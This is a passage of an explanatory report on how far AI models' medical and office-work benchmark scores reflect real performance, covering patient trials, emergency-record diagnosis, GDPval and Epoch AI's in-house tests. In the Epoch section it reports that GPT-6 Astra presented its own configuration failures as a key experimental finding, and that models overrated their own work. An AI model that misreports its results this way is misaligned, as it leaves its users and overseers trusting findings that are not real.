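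The simulated patients also behaved too consistently. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they got the level of care right in all ten attempts or in none, whereas real people's answers to the same scenario varied. The simulated patients' results on naming conditions were unrelated to the real participants' results.

The simulated patients' choices of care were more informative, at least for GPT-4o. Bean and colleagues report a regression slope of 0.33, give or take 0.25, meaning that real users were about 33 percentage points more likely to choose correctly in a scenario where the simulated patients always succeeded than in one where they always failed. A developer could use such a test to find some of the harder cases, but it would still have overestimated how well people do on average and would not have shown which conditions they fail to name.

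### From a complete case to a conversation

In Kane's chain from a test score to a decision, the weak step here is extrapolation, which goes from knowledge to practice. The models had the knowledge that exam questions test, since they named a relevant condition in nearly all the scenarios. They can't have memorised the answers, because the doctors wrote the scenarios for the trial.

Extrapolation from exam scores failed in two places. Even when given a complete case, the models often chose the wrong level of care. In conversation, people also left out important facts and failed to pick out the chatbot's correct suggestions. An exam vignette avoids the second problem because its author has already collected the facts, and collecting them is a large part of a doctor's work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic study of 80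 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's own account matched the one finally accepted.

Unlike a medical graduate, a chatbot that has taken a medical exam has had no supervised practice at questioning patients. Fraser, Coiera and Wong had objected to Babylon's tests partly because doctors entered the symptoms.

### Newer models

The chatbots in the trial are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the version tested, and that its current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit.

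More follow-up questions should help with missing information if they are the right ones and come early enough. In July 2026 Hua and colleagues sent vague opening messages to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases that sounded harmless at first or gave little detail, including a sore leg that turned out to be a possible blood clot. In 9 of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

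In 8 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply included at least three questions whose answers could affect how urgent the case was. But the advice often came first, and a patient who felt ill might stop reading before reaching the questions. In one case, a patient who wrote about vomiting and possible food poisoning later turned out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin dose. None of the three models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply.

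Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction to ask first and advise later. After that, no model gave self-care advice in its first reply, but only one of the three asked the vomiting patient about illness or medication, the decisive fact in that case. The experiment had only four cases and used scripted or simulated patients, so it can't establish how often real people would come to harm. Hua and colleagues also point out that giving some advice before asking questions isn't always unsafe.

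OpenAI launched a health service, ChatGPT Health, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* used 60 cases written by clinicians and found that the service underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours. According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect typical use, in which it expects people to ask follow-up questions and give more context.

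*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports OpenAI. It tested five leading models on 17 scenarios and found them 6.4 percentage points more accurate with messages like those a patient might write than under the constrained format of the earlier test. The models recognised the urgency of diabetic ketoacidosis every time. Forcing a model to choose between options A, B, C and D caused some of the failures.

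The Oxford team's figure of 56% for the models alone may be too low for the same reason, since the models had to choose from five levels of care. This objection applies less to the participants' results, because the chatbots could answer participants freely. Neither study of ChatGPT Health's performance involved patients, so neither can settle whether newer models help the public.

Two studies with people are more encouraging. One of them, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, reports a randomised trial with 68 medical students. Students who used a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. In a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

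Medical students know which findings to report and can better judge an answer, so they may avoid both problems seen in the Oxford trial. The diseases were also less familiar than the common conditions used in Oxford. Bean and colleagues had warned that results might differ for rare conditions, where a person's own knowledge and a quick search are less likely to be enough.

Google researchers Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built an AI that asks about a person's situation before it answers, and ran four studies with 163 people who had health questions of their own. In a blinded comparison, participants found it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary AI. However, they were rating the conversations, and people can find a conversation reassuring even when it leads to the wrong advice.

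A much larger Chinese trial, which finished in July 2025, could provide better evidence. Its target was 6,360 members of the public, according to Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes records from trial registries. The trial compared two DeepSeek models with search engines on 48 cases and asked people for their own answers first, so it can measure whether each tool improved them. The researchers excluded anyone who spent under six minutes on the task with a model, but only those who spent under three minutes with a search engine, which might favour the models. No results seem to have been published, and no published trial seems to have repeated the Oxford comparison with models from 2026, so how well the public does with them remains unknown.

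### Role-playing and web searches

The participants were not ill. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford, told the New York Times that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they would ask about their own health. A participant paid £2.25 may accept the first plausible answer, while someone in pain knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to keep asking.

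Real patients could also do worse than the participants, who had the important facts on the page in front of them and did not have to type while frightened or exhausted. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic trials once chatbots succeed in trials like this one. The control group was role-playing too, so role-playing alone doesn't explain why that group named conditions better than the chatbot users did. It does give reason to doubt that exactly a third of real patients using a chatbot would name the right illness.

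The control group could search the web, which is the obvious alternative for someone deciding whether to use a chatbot. This is sometimes treated as a flaw because it compares the chatbots with Google instead of with no help at all. The comparison also depends on time and place. Many participants who searched ended up on the NHS website, and people in countries without a similar public service might find worse information. AI summaries were not yet common in search results in 2024, so a control group today would probably read AI-written advice as well.

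### "Terrible doctors"

The paper concludes that none of the three models was "ready for deployment in direct patient care". 404 Media's headline was *Chatbots Make Terrible Doctors, New Study Finds*. Bean and colleagues use similar wording on their own research group's website, where they write that chatbots "still make terrible doctors".

The trial can't show how chatbots compare with doctors, because no participant consulted a doctor. The three doctors who set the right answers had written the cases. A GP who had to rely on what these participants chose to mention would presumably have asked better questions, but would also have made some mistakes, and nobody measured how many.

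The group also tells readers on its website that they are better off using online searches or their own judgement. The trial gives some support for preferring online searches when naming a condition, but the groups did about equally well at deciding where to go for help. The trial did not test the advice to use one's own judgement, since no group had to rely on that alone.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* that asking a language model about symptoms "can be dangerous". The headache conversation justifies that warning but doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous than search engines. People who used search engines also underestimated how urgent their cases were.

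The Science News headline *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* had the finding nearly backwards, since the questions were invented and the chatbots could usually name the illness when given the full facts. The article included a more accurate summary from Adam Mahdi, the senior author: "AI has the medical knowledge, but people struggle to get useful advice from it". The publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), had the most careful title, but the release wrongly said that every participant received all ten scenarios.

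## Tests on emergency patients' records and on office work

In the Oxford trial, chatbots often lacked important facts because members of the public didn't know which ones to mention. Hospital records, by contrast, contain what nurses and doctors thought worth writing down. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in Science on 30 April 2026, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave such records to an OpenAI model and compared its diagnoses with those of physicians. They also tested an earlier version of the model on five sets of written cases. The study provides better evidence than any exam score that a language model can do part of a doctor's work, though a smaller part than some of the coverage implied.

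### Five sets of written cases

The team came mainly from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital. For the written cases, they used o1-preview, a model released in September 2024 that, like o3, reasons at length before answering.

The first set was 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which has supplied test cases for diagnostic software since the 1950s. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 52%. Some of the cases may have been in its training data, but the list included the right diagnosis in 73.5% of cases published after the data ended and 79.8% of earlier ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The model chose the correct next test to order in 87.5% of cases.

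In the second set, physicians marked how well the model explained its reasoning at four stages of 20 virtual patient visits. It got full marks for 78 of 80 answers, compared with 28 of 80 for fully trained physicians. Thorough write-ups earn higher marks, and a model, unlike a doctor, can produce one in almost no time. The researchers also measured what share of the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss were in the first list. The model's median was 92%, not significantly better than the physicians'.

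The third set tested decisions about what to do next for a patient, and the fourth tested diagnosis. For both, the researchers took the scores of GPT-4 and the physicians from earlier studies.

| Median score | Five management cases | Six diagnostic cases |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview alone | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 alone | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% | 74% |

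On the management cases, o1-preview scored an estimated 48 percentage points higher than physicians using their usual resources (95% confidence interval 38 to 59). On the six diagnostic cases it was about 20 points ahead, but with so few cases the confidence interval just includes zero. Nobody has ever released those six cases publicly, so a model can't have memorised them.

In the fifth set, the model estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. Its estimates were about as good as GPT-4's and varied much less than those of 553 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

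The paper's abstract says the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. It did on average, but the researchers list the dangerous diagnoses and the six diagnostic cases among their limitations because the model showed no robust improvement on either.

### Seventy-six emergency patients

The researchers tested the finished version of the model, o1, on real records. They randomly sampled patients who came to Beth Israel's emergency department within a two-week period and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. The published results cover 76 of these patients.

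The researchers divided each record into three stages: triage, when a nurse decides how soon a doctor should see the patient; the emergency doctor's assessment; and admission. At each stage, the model and two specialists in internal medicine read the same text and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two of the study's authors, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to establish the final diagnosis. They then scored every list from 0 to 5. The table shows how often a list contained the final diagnosis or something very close to it.

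| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, the model was right or nearly right for 51 patients, and the two physicians for 42 and 38. By admission, when there was much more to read, the model was right or nearly right for only two more patients than the better physician. The differences were significant at the first two stages but not at the third.

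Doctors and language models write differently, so the raters might have recognised the model's style. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, explains how the researchers disguised the answers. They used software to extract the diagnoses from each answer and a separate language model to spell out abbreviations such as "PE" (pulmonary embolism), which left a plain ranked list. An emergency physician compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one error.

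Kanjee and Rodman also had to guess who had written each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and the other for 94.4%, so the researchers' description of the blinding as successful is mostly fair. However, the first rater guessed correctly for 15.2% of the lists, which means that more than nine in ten of that rater's guesses were right. A few lists must still have been recognisable, but the raters would have had to mark nearly all of them unfairly to produce the gap at triage.

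The scorers gave the same score to only 54% of the lists before settling their differences by discussion. This disagreement makes each percentage in the table less precise, but it doesn't obviously favor the model.

### From a list of diagnoses to a decision

This is a much harder test than an exam vignette because nobody had tidied the records or made sure that they contained the answer. Babylon's 2018 test used only invented patients whose conditions the software was built to cover, whereas this sample included whoever the hospital had admitted.

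Still, as with the clinicians' queries at NYU, a professional had already put the problem into words. The triage record included the nurse's note and a presumptive diagnosis. Later records added the emergency doctor's reasoning, then the admitting doctor's assessment and plan. The two physicians read the same notes as the model, so the comparison is fair. But the model had other doctors' conclusions to draw on when it scored 81.6% at admission, so that figure doesn't show how often it would work out a case by itself.

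The sample also left out everyone who went home. Emergency doctors have to decide who can safely leave, and a model that flagged every patient as possibly seriously ill would score better on patients who needed a hospital bed than on those who didn't. The physicians in the comparison were two internists, who don't normally work in triage. Emergency specialists might have done better at that stage, where the model's lead was largest.

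Brodeur and colleagues call the emergency experiment a proof of concept. They note that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately than about the exact diagnosis. The model worked only from text, while a doctor can see how distressed a patient is. The researchers tested six of the dozens of aspects of clinical reasoning that others have identified, and covered only internal and emergency medicine. They conclude that prospective trials are urgently needed, which would follow patients from the time they arrive and measure what happens to them when doctors have the model's advice.

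### "Did better than doctors"

Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports the result correctly, but "real-world test" somewhat overstates how realistic the test was. The test used real records of patients whom doctors had already treated, and nobody acted on the model's advice.

The full headline of Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026) ends with "To Warrant Clinical Testing" and almost exactly matches the researchers' conclusion. But the article also said that the model outperformed physicians at "making emergency room decisions", although the emergency experiment scored lists of diagnoses, not decisions. Arjun Manrai, one of the senior authors, told the same outlet that the team had tested the model against "virtually every benchmark", which is hard to reconcile with testing six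 aspects out of dozens.

Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients* was the most careful of the three. Its headline added that the result doesn't mean computers will replace clinicians, and the article said that the model had used only written documentation.

The researchers had earlier made a stronger claim than any of these headlines. In the previous version of their paper, they used "superhuman" in the title and reported "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", although the same two results were non-significant. Science published the paper without "superhuman" in the title.

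### AI alone and doctors using AI

Hospitals usually plan to give AI to doctors because they assume the two together will do better than either alone. An essay in JAMA in August 2026 argued that AI alone may surpass doctors working with AI.

The six diagnostic cases support this to some extent. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but physicians who could consult it scored 76%, hardly more than physicians who couldn't. They seem to have missed much of what it could offer, as the participants in the Oxford trial did. The management cases don't show this gap, since GPT-4 alone scored 42% and physicians with GPT-4 scored 41%. The much higher score of o1-preview doesn't settle the matter, because the physicians it is compared with were using the older GPT-4, and nobody in the study worked with o1-preview.

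Some arithmetic shows why the essay could turn out to be right. Suppose a model gives the right answer in a share *a* of cases. A doctor who checks its answers corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. The two together beat the model alone only if

*r* × (1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*

If a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor wrongly overrules 5% of its correct answers, the doctor introduces 4.5 errors in every 100 cases. To make up for them, the doctor has to catch at least 45% of the model's mistakes. If the model is right 99% of the time and the doctor wrongly overrules it at the same rate, the doctor introduces about five errors in every 100 cases and has only one mistake to catch. The doctor would do better to leave the answers alone or to overrule the model far more selectively.

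The strongest objection to this sum is that it counts all errors equally. A doctor who wrongly changes five minor diagnoses but catches one missed heart attack lowers the score, even though the patients are safer. Published averages rarely show which errors the doctors caught.

The marking also favours a model that writes at length. In the diagnostic cases, a test-taker earned points for naming up to three possible diagnoses, listing evidence for and against each, and suggesting next steps. A doctor who sees the answer at once may not write all of that down, and would then lose points without being more likely to harm a patient.

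"AI alone" is also a misleading description of tests like these, because clinicians had already examined the patients. The tests address who should make the final judgment on a completed file, which matters to hospitals but is a narrower question than whether they need doctors. The way doctors use AI can also change. For example, a hospital could ask doctors to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the model's, and test whether this helps them use the model better. Comparing a model with doctors who have had little guidance in using it doesn't show how well the two could work together.

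### GDPval

A patient's later record often shows what was wrong. Most office work has no such answer to check against, so a test of it needs someone to judge quality. When OpenAI introduced GPT-4 in 2023, it published a table of exam percentiles. In September 2025 it announced GDPval, a different kind of test in which experts compare a model's finished work with a professional's. The name comes from gross domestic product (GDP), which the company used as a starting point for choosing the tasks, according to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025).

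In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. They built tasks from representative work by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. The tasks cover most of the activities that the US government lists for these occupations. OpenAI's first published scores came from 220 of these tasks.

Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes three of these tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer prepares a quote for a client. The model receives the client's request and a spreadsheet of prices, and must look up the relevant World Health Organization standards on the web and produce a spreadsheet. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm turns two field reports and some images into a report on an insurance claim. In the third, a government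 employee answers an email about a retirement savings plan.

The tasks in GDPval are to produce things that people get paid to make, so readers have to extrapolate much less from a GDPval score than from a bar exam score to draw conclusions about work. The bar exam's practical tasks come closest to GDPval's, but they cover only one profession.

### What "wins or ties" counts

For each task, an expert in the field sees the instructions and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one from the model and one from a professional. The model wins, ties or loses. OpenAI's headline figure combines wins and ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, charts the share of wins by default, with wins plus ties as an option.

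The choice between these makes a large difference. If *t* is the share of ties, two equally good workers would each win half of the remaining comparisons. The wins-or-ties score of a model that is exactly as good as the professionals would therefore be

(1 − *t*) / 2 + *t* = (1 + *t*) / 2

A score of 50% on wins or ties means equality only if there are no ties. If experts call 20% of the comparisons a tie, an equally good model would score 40% on wins alone and 60% on wins or ties, so a model that scores 50% on wins or ties is still behind.

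The first scores were well short of equality with professionals. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* reports that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, won or tied 13.7% of its comparisons and that GPT-5 scored nearly three times as much. GPT-5's score was therefore about 40%, which means the experts preferred the professional's work in about six tasks out of ten. The full headline adds "in a wide range of jobs" and reads like a claim of equality.

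Both models are old now. In the version of their paper presented at a machine learning conference, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) report that the leading models' scores have been rising at a roughly steady rate. They describe the best models as approaching experts "in deliverable quality", meaning the quality of the finished document or file. That wording is more accurate than a claim about jobs, because the experts compared the quality of deliverables.

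### What "matches industry professionals" leaves out

If a company announces that its model matches or beats industry professionals on 80% of tasks, that does not mean the model can do 80% of a professional's job or that its work is good enough to use 80% of the time, though a reader might conclude either. An expert may prefer the professional's version of an email when both would have satisfied the customer, and may prefer the model's version of a report when neither is fit to send.

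The comparison also starts after someone has decided what needs doing. The account manager's task comes with the client's request attached and the price list in the right format. At work, the manager may first have to notice that the client is losing patience, ask a colleague which discounts still apply, and judge whether to send a quote at all. Some GDPval tasks require the model to look for information, but it is already clear what information is needed.

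Models score much lower on benchmarks that require them to find the relevant information themselves. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes AA-Briefcase, which simulates projects lasting several weeks. The information a model needs is scattered across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files. Claude Fable 5, the best model on the test, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model met even half the criteria.

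The 3% sounds worse than it is, because all-or-nothing marking lowers scores, as it did on the Polish exam questions. A model that met each of 20 criteria 85% of the time, independently of the rest, would meet all 20 in only about 4% of attempts. An employer might be glad to have such work as a draft, but someone would have to go through the same scattered files to check it before sending it to a client.

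Rare, expensive errors are also hard to see in a wins-or-ties score. In the equipment quote example, suppose (with invented numbers) that a model saves the company $200 on each quote, but one quote in 100 contains a wrong price that costs $50,000. A careful expert would mark the wrong price as a loss for the model, but it would count no more than a loss over untidy formatting. The model could win or tie 99 of 100 comparisons while saving the company $20,000 and losing it $50,000, a net loss of $30,000.

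The result also depends heavily on which work the test includes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. As with GDPval, people compare an AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out, the best system scored 2.5%. In July 2026 Fable 5 scored 15.8%, and the next best model scored 8.3%. That is fast progress, but someone who had read only about GDPval would probably have expected a far higher score.

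### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tried to find out whether AI could do its own staff's jobs, starting with Anson Ho, a senior researcher. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* reports that Ho gave AI agents some of his regular tasks in February 2026 and that the agents failed all of them. Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade.

In a larger test in October, the group gave six leading models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

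The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its staff, written out as a list of requirements. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, since the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. It also says that Epoch would have rejected or asked for changes to every piece of this work if a member of staff had handed it in.

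In one serious error, GPT-6 Astra was running a small experiment on other models and set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A strong model would probably answer an exam question about this kind of mistake correctly, but that wouldn't show that it can notice the mistake in its own experiment without being asked.

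The second round came in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% again, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model check its own output.

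Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two leading models, are roughly tied on the index that Epoch compiles from many standard benchmarks, but they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. The exact gap is uncertain because there were so few tasks, and another office might find it smaller or reversed. Still, someone choosing between the models by their index scores would have had no reason to expect that one would need much less correction than the other on Epoch's work.

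A reader who hears only that no model met the standard on any task would underestimate the models, partly because of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Like a licensing exam, the test therefore leaves out something its candidates find easy.

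The standard is also demanding. Colleagues often send each other's drafts back for changes, so a score below 100% doesn't by itself mean that an employee would have done better. Epoch tested whether a model could replace a person on a task, with one attempt and no help, but most people who use AI at work can point out a mistake and ask for another version. Whether a draft that scores 82% saves them time depends on how long it takes to find its faults, which Epoch's scores don't measure.

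## What patients and doctors conclude when told how well an AI performs

Epoch's staff could judge a model's drafts by reading them, but most patients can't judge a diagnosis that way, so they have to rely on what they are told about the system that produced it. No published experiment seems to have given patients or doctors an AI's licensing exam score and measured how it affected their trust. The closest evidence comes from experiments that tested the effects of other claims, such as that an AI diagnoses better than a specialist.

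### Choosing between two visits about a rash

Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 3,000 American adults in December 2024. Respondents imagined going to a clinic with a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. An AI would analyse a photograph of the rash and offer an initial diagnosis. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, chose one from each pair, and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis.

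The researchers randomly varied six features of the visits so they could estimate each feature's effect separately. Trust followed nearly the same pattern as choice.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +32.5 points |
| AI about the same as a specialist | AI worse than a GP | +24.8 points |
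| AI about the same as a GP | AI worse than a GP | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known hospital group | Not certified | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 points |

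These effects are in percentage points, although the paper describes respondents as 18.4% more likely to choose a visit with a clinician, and the University of Michigan's press release, *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, gives the largest effect as "up to 32.5%". A reader could mistake that for a relative increase, such as a rise from 40% to 53%. Respondents had to pick one visit from every pair, so the average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen, and the four levels of performance came up about equally often. The effects therefore imply that people chose an AI worse than a GP about 31% of the time and an AI better than a specialist about 63% of the time, roughly twice as often.

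Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered more than anything else, including a clinician's presence. That ranking depends on which performance levels are compared. The 32.5-point difference is between an AI that is worse than an ordinary GP and one that is better than a specialist. The difference between an AI as good as a GP and one better than a specialist is 13.4 points, which is less than the effect of a clinician's presence. Respondents' own explanations mentioned the two factors almost equally often, at about 26% for the AI's performance and 23% for the clinician. The press release's headline puts the clinician first, although its text reports that performance counted for more.

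The experiment shows how strongly people would respond to a claim about an AI's performance if they accepted it. Respondents were given the AI's performance as a fact, so they had no reason to ask who had measured it or how. Outside a survey, "better than a specialist" is someone's conclusion from a test, which may have used clearer photographs than the patient's own. The experiment didn't test how readily people would accept such a conclusion, or whether an exam score would lead them to it. The results also aren't evidence that people trust AI too much, since anyone offered a better diagnosis at the same price should take it.

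### A label for a heart monitor

Patients may want more than a comparison with doctors. Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to blood clots. The labels varied in eight facts, including performance, which meant how often the device was right about people who had the condition and about people who didn't. Patients compared 16 pairs of labels and chose the device they would trust more and the one they would be more likely to use.

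Information about regulatory approval raised the chance that patients would trust a device by 19.3 percentage points. High performance, compared with low, raised it by 16.6 points, a doctor's checks on the results by 15.5, and a statement of what the device added to usual care by 14.1. For willingness to use the device, the doctor's checks had the largest effect, at 17.9 points, and performance the third largest, at 14.9. As in the rash experiment, the effect of performance depends on how far apart the researchers set the high and low levels, so the order of the top four factors is weak evidence of their relative importance.

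Zhu and colleagues also varied whether the device had passed an external validation, which tests a system on data from outside the setting where it was developed, or only an internal one. External validation raised trust by just 2.8 points. This much smaller effect is more worrying, because a detection rate measured on the developer's own patients may not hold for others. A careful reader would want to know about the validation before relying much on the performance figure.

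The researchers suspect that the idea of validation was too abstract for many patients, and that words like "tested and evaluated" reassured them in both versions. The instructions also told patients to imagine that their own doctor had recommended the device. People might pay more attention to validation if the label explained what could go wrong without it.

Patients agreed in 84% of ratings that a label was easy to understand, though in 27% they agreed that reading it was too mentally demanding. Zhu and colleagues infer that a lack of understanding did not explain patients' preferences. But patients were judging their own understanding, and nobody tested it with a question that had a right answer.

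Such a question could have been surprisingly hard, because a patient could find a figure like "95%" easy to read and still badly misjudge what an alert means. In an invented example, a device detects 95% of cases and correctly clears 95% of people without the condition, and 20 of every 1,000 wearers have it. The device will alert 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of the 68 alerts, or 28%, will be right.

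The performance figure also had less effect on patients with low health literacy, who might need the most help understanding it. High performance raised their trust by 11 points, compared with 22 points among patients with high health literacy. Since 78% of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree, the average effect may be smaller in the general public.

### What doctors value in a model's answer

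Doctors can judge whether an answer is medically sound, so they depend less than patients do on a developer's figures. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), senior physicians wrote nine cases. Six language models and several doctors questioned a simulated patient in each case, made a diagnosis and proposed a treatment. Another 37 physicians, who had reference answers, scored and ranked the results.

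The researchers combined these judgements into a score for each model's perceived ability and compared it with the model's accuracy on DiagnosisArena, a benchmark built from real clinical cases. They left out multiple-choice tests because models that excel at them don't necessarily do well on DiagnosisArena.

Physicians generally thought more highly of models with higher benchmark scores, but their opinion seemed to improve less as scores approached the top. A curve fitted the data almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.97), but there were only six models, and a flexible curve can pass close to almost any six points. The close fit is therefore not good evidence of the trend's exact shape, though the general trend is believable.

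The physicians' overall rankings depended most on whether they considered an answer acceptable and safe to act on, then on the logic of the questions put to the patient, and less on the accuracy of the diagnosis. One physician complained that a model had suggested tuberculosis without asking about the relevant tests. Another described a model that recommended large volumes of fluid for a patient with kidney injury after heart failure, which the patient's weakened heart could not have handled. DiagnosisArena would not detect either fault, because Xu and colleagues scored it by whether a model's first diagnosis was right.

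The physicians were not generally dismissive of the models, and they ranked the best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, slightly above the senior specialists. But they never saw the benchmark scores, and they were rating finished answers rather than deciding whether to rely on a model with their own patients. The study therefore gives a good idea of what doctors look for in an answer, but it did not test how a published score affects their trust before they see one.

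### When people trust AI too little

Most people don't start out believing an AI is as good as a doctor. Sobolev and Sleboda (2025), in *Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence and the Effect of ChatGPT*, analysed answers from 10,035 American adults surveyed in 2024. Of these, 15.1% would trust an AI's diagnosis as much as or more than a human expert's. The other 84.9% includes people who answered "not sure", so not all of them trusted it less.

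People who had heard of systems like ChatGPT, or had used one, were more likely to be among the 15.1%. The odds were 74% higher for those who had heard of them, which is a smaller difference than it sounds. If 10% of people who had never heard of such systems trusted an AI's diagnosis that much, about 16% of those who had heard of them would. The survey also can't show whether using ChatGPT increases trust or trusting people are quicker to try it.

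In an international survey of about 14,000 patients at 74 clinics, those who rated their own health as worse were more likely to reject the use of AI (Hellmich, 2025).

Survey answers like these don't show that people trust AI too little. Respondents to the American survey answered a question about "AI giving a health diagnosis" that didn't specify a system, and many systems in 2024 deserved less trust than a doctor. Experiments that keep the advice the same and change only its source are better evidence.

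For *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 American adults conversations about cholesterol, chest pain and freezing eggs. One group read that the advice came from a registered nurse, another that it came from an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, and a third that it came from ChatGPT. For the advice on cholesterol and chest pain, the human nurse averaged 3.53 out of 5 for credibility, the AI nurse 3.13 and ChatGPT 3.21. All three groups read the same advice, so its quality can't explain the lower ratings for AI.

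Doctors can lose trust just by using AI. Patient Care Online (2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 1,300 people saw adverts for a family doctor that were identical except that some mentioned AI. People whose advert mentioned AI rated the doctor lower on competence, trustworthiness and empathy, and were less willing to book an appointment. This was true even when the AI only did administrative work, although the competence rating then fell only slightly, from 3.85 to 3.71 out of 5.

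A true claim about performance could help patients who would otherwise turn down a good tool. Bracic and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Robertson and colleagues, in which people were substantially more likely to choose an AI when told it was accurate. But Sobolev and Sleboda cite other work in which people resisted medical AI even when it was more accurate than clinicians. Performance claims can probably reduce the gap between patients' trust in AI and their trust in clinicians, but not eliminate it.

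It is less clear whether a licensing exam score would work in the same way. People who assume that what is hard for humans is hard for an AI might take "passed the medical licensing exam" to mean "works at a doctor's level". The rash experiment suggests that this reading could have a large effect on their choices. They might instead treat the exam pass as a label, like the AI nurse's specialised training. Landrum and colleagues had expected people to see that training as a sign of expertise, but participants found the AI nurse no more credible than ChatGPT. An exam pass is partly a credential and partly a measurement, so neither experiment settles how people would interpret it.

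### Inaccurate answers from an unnamed source

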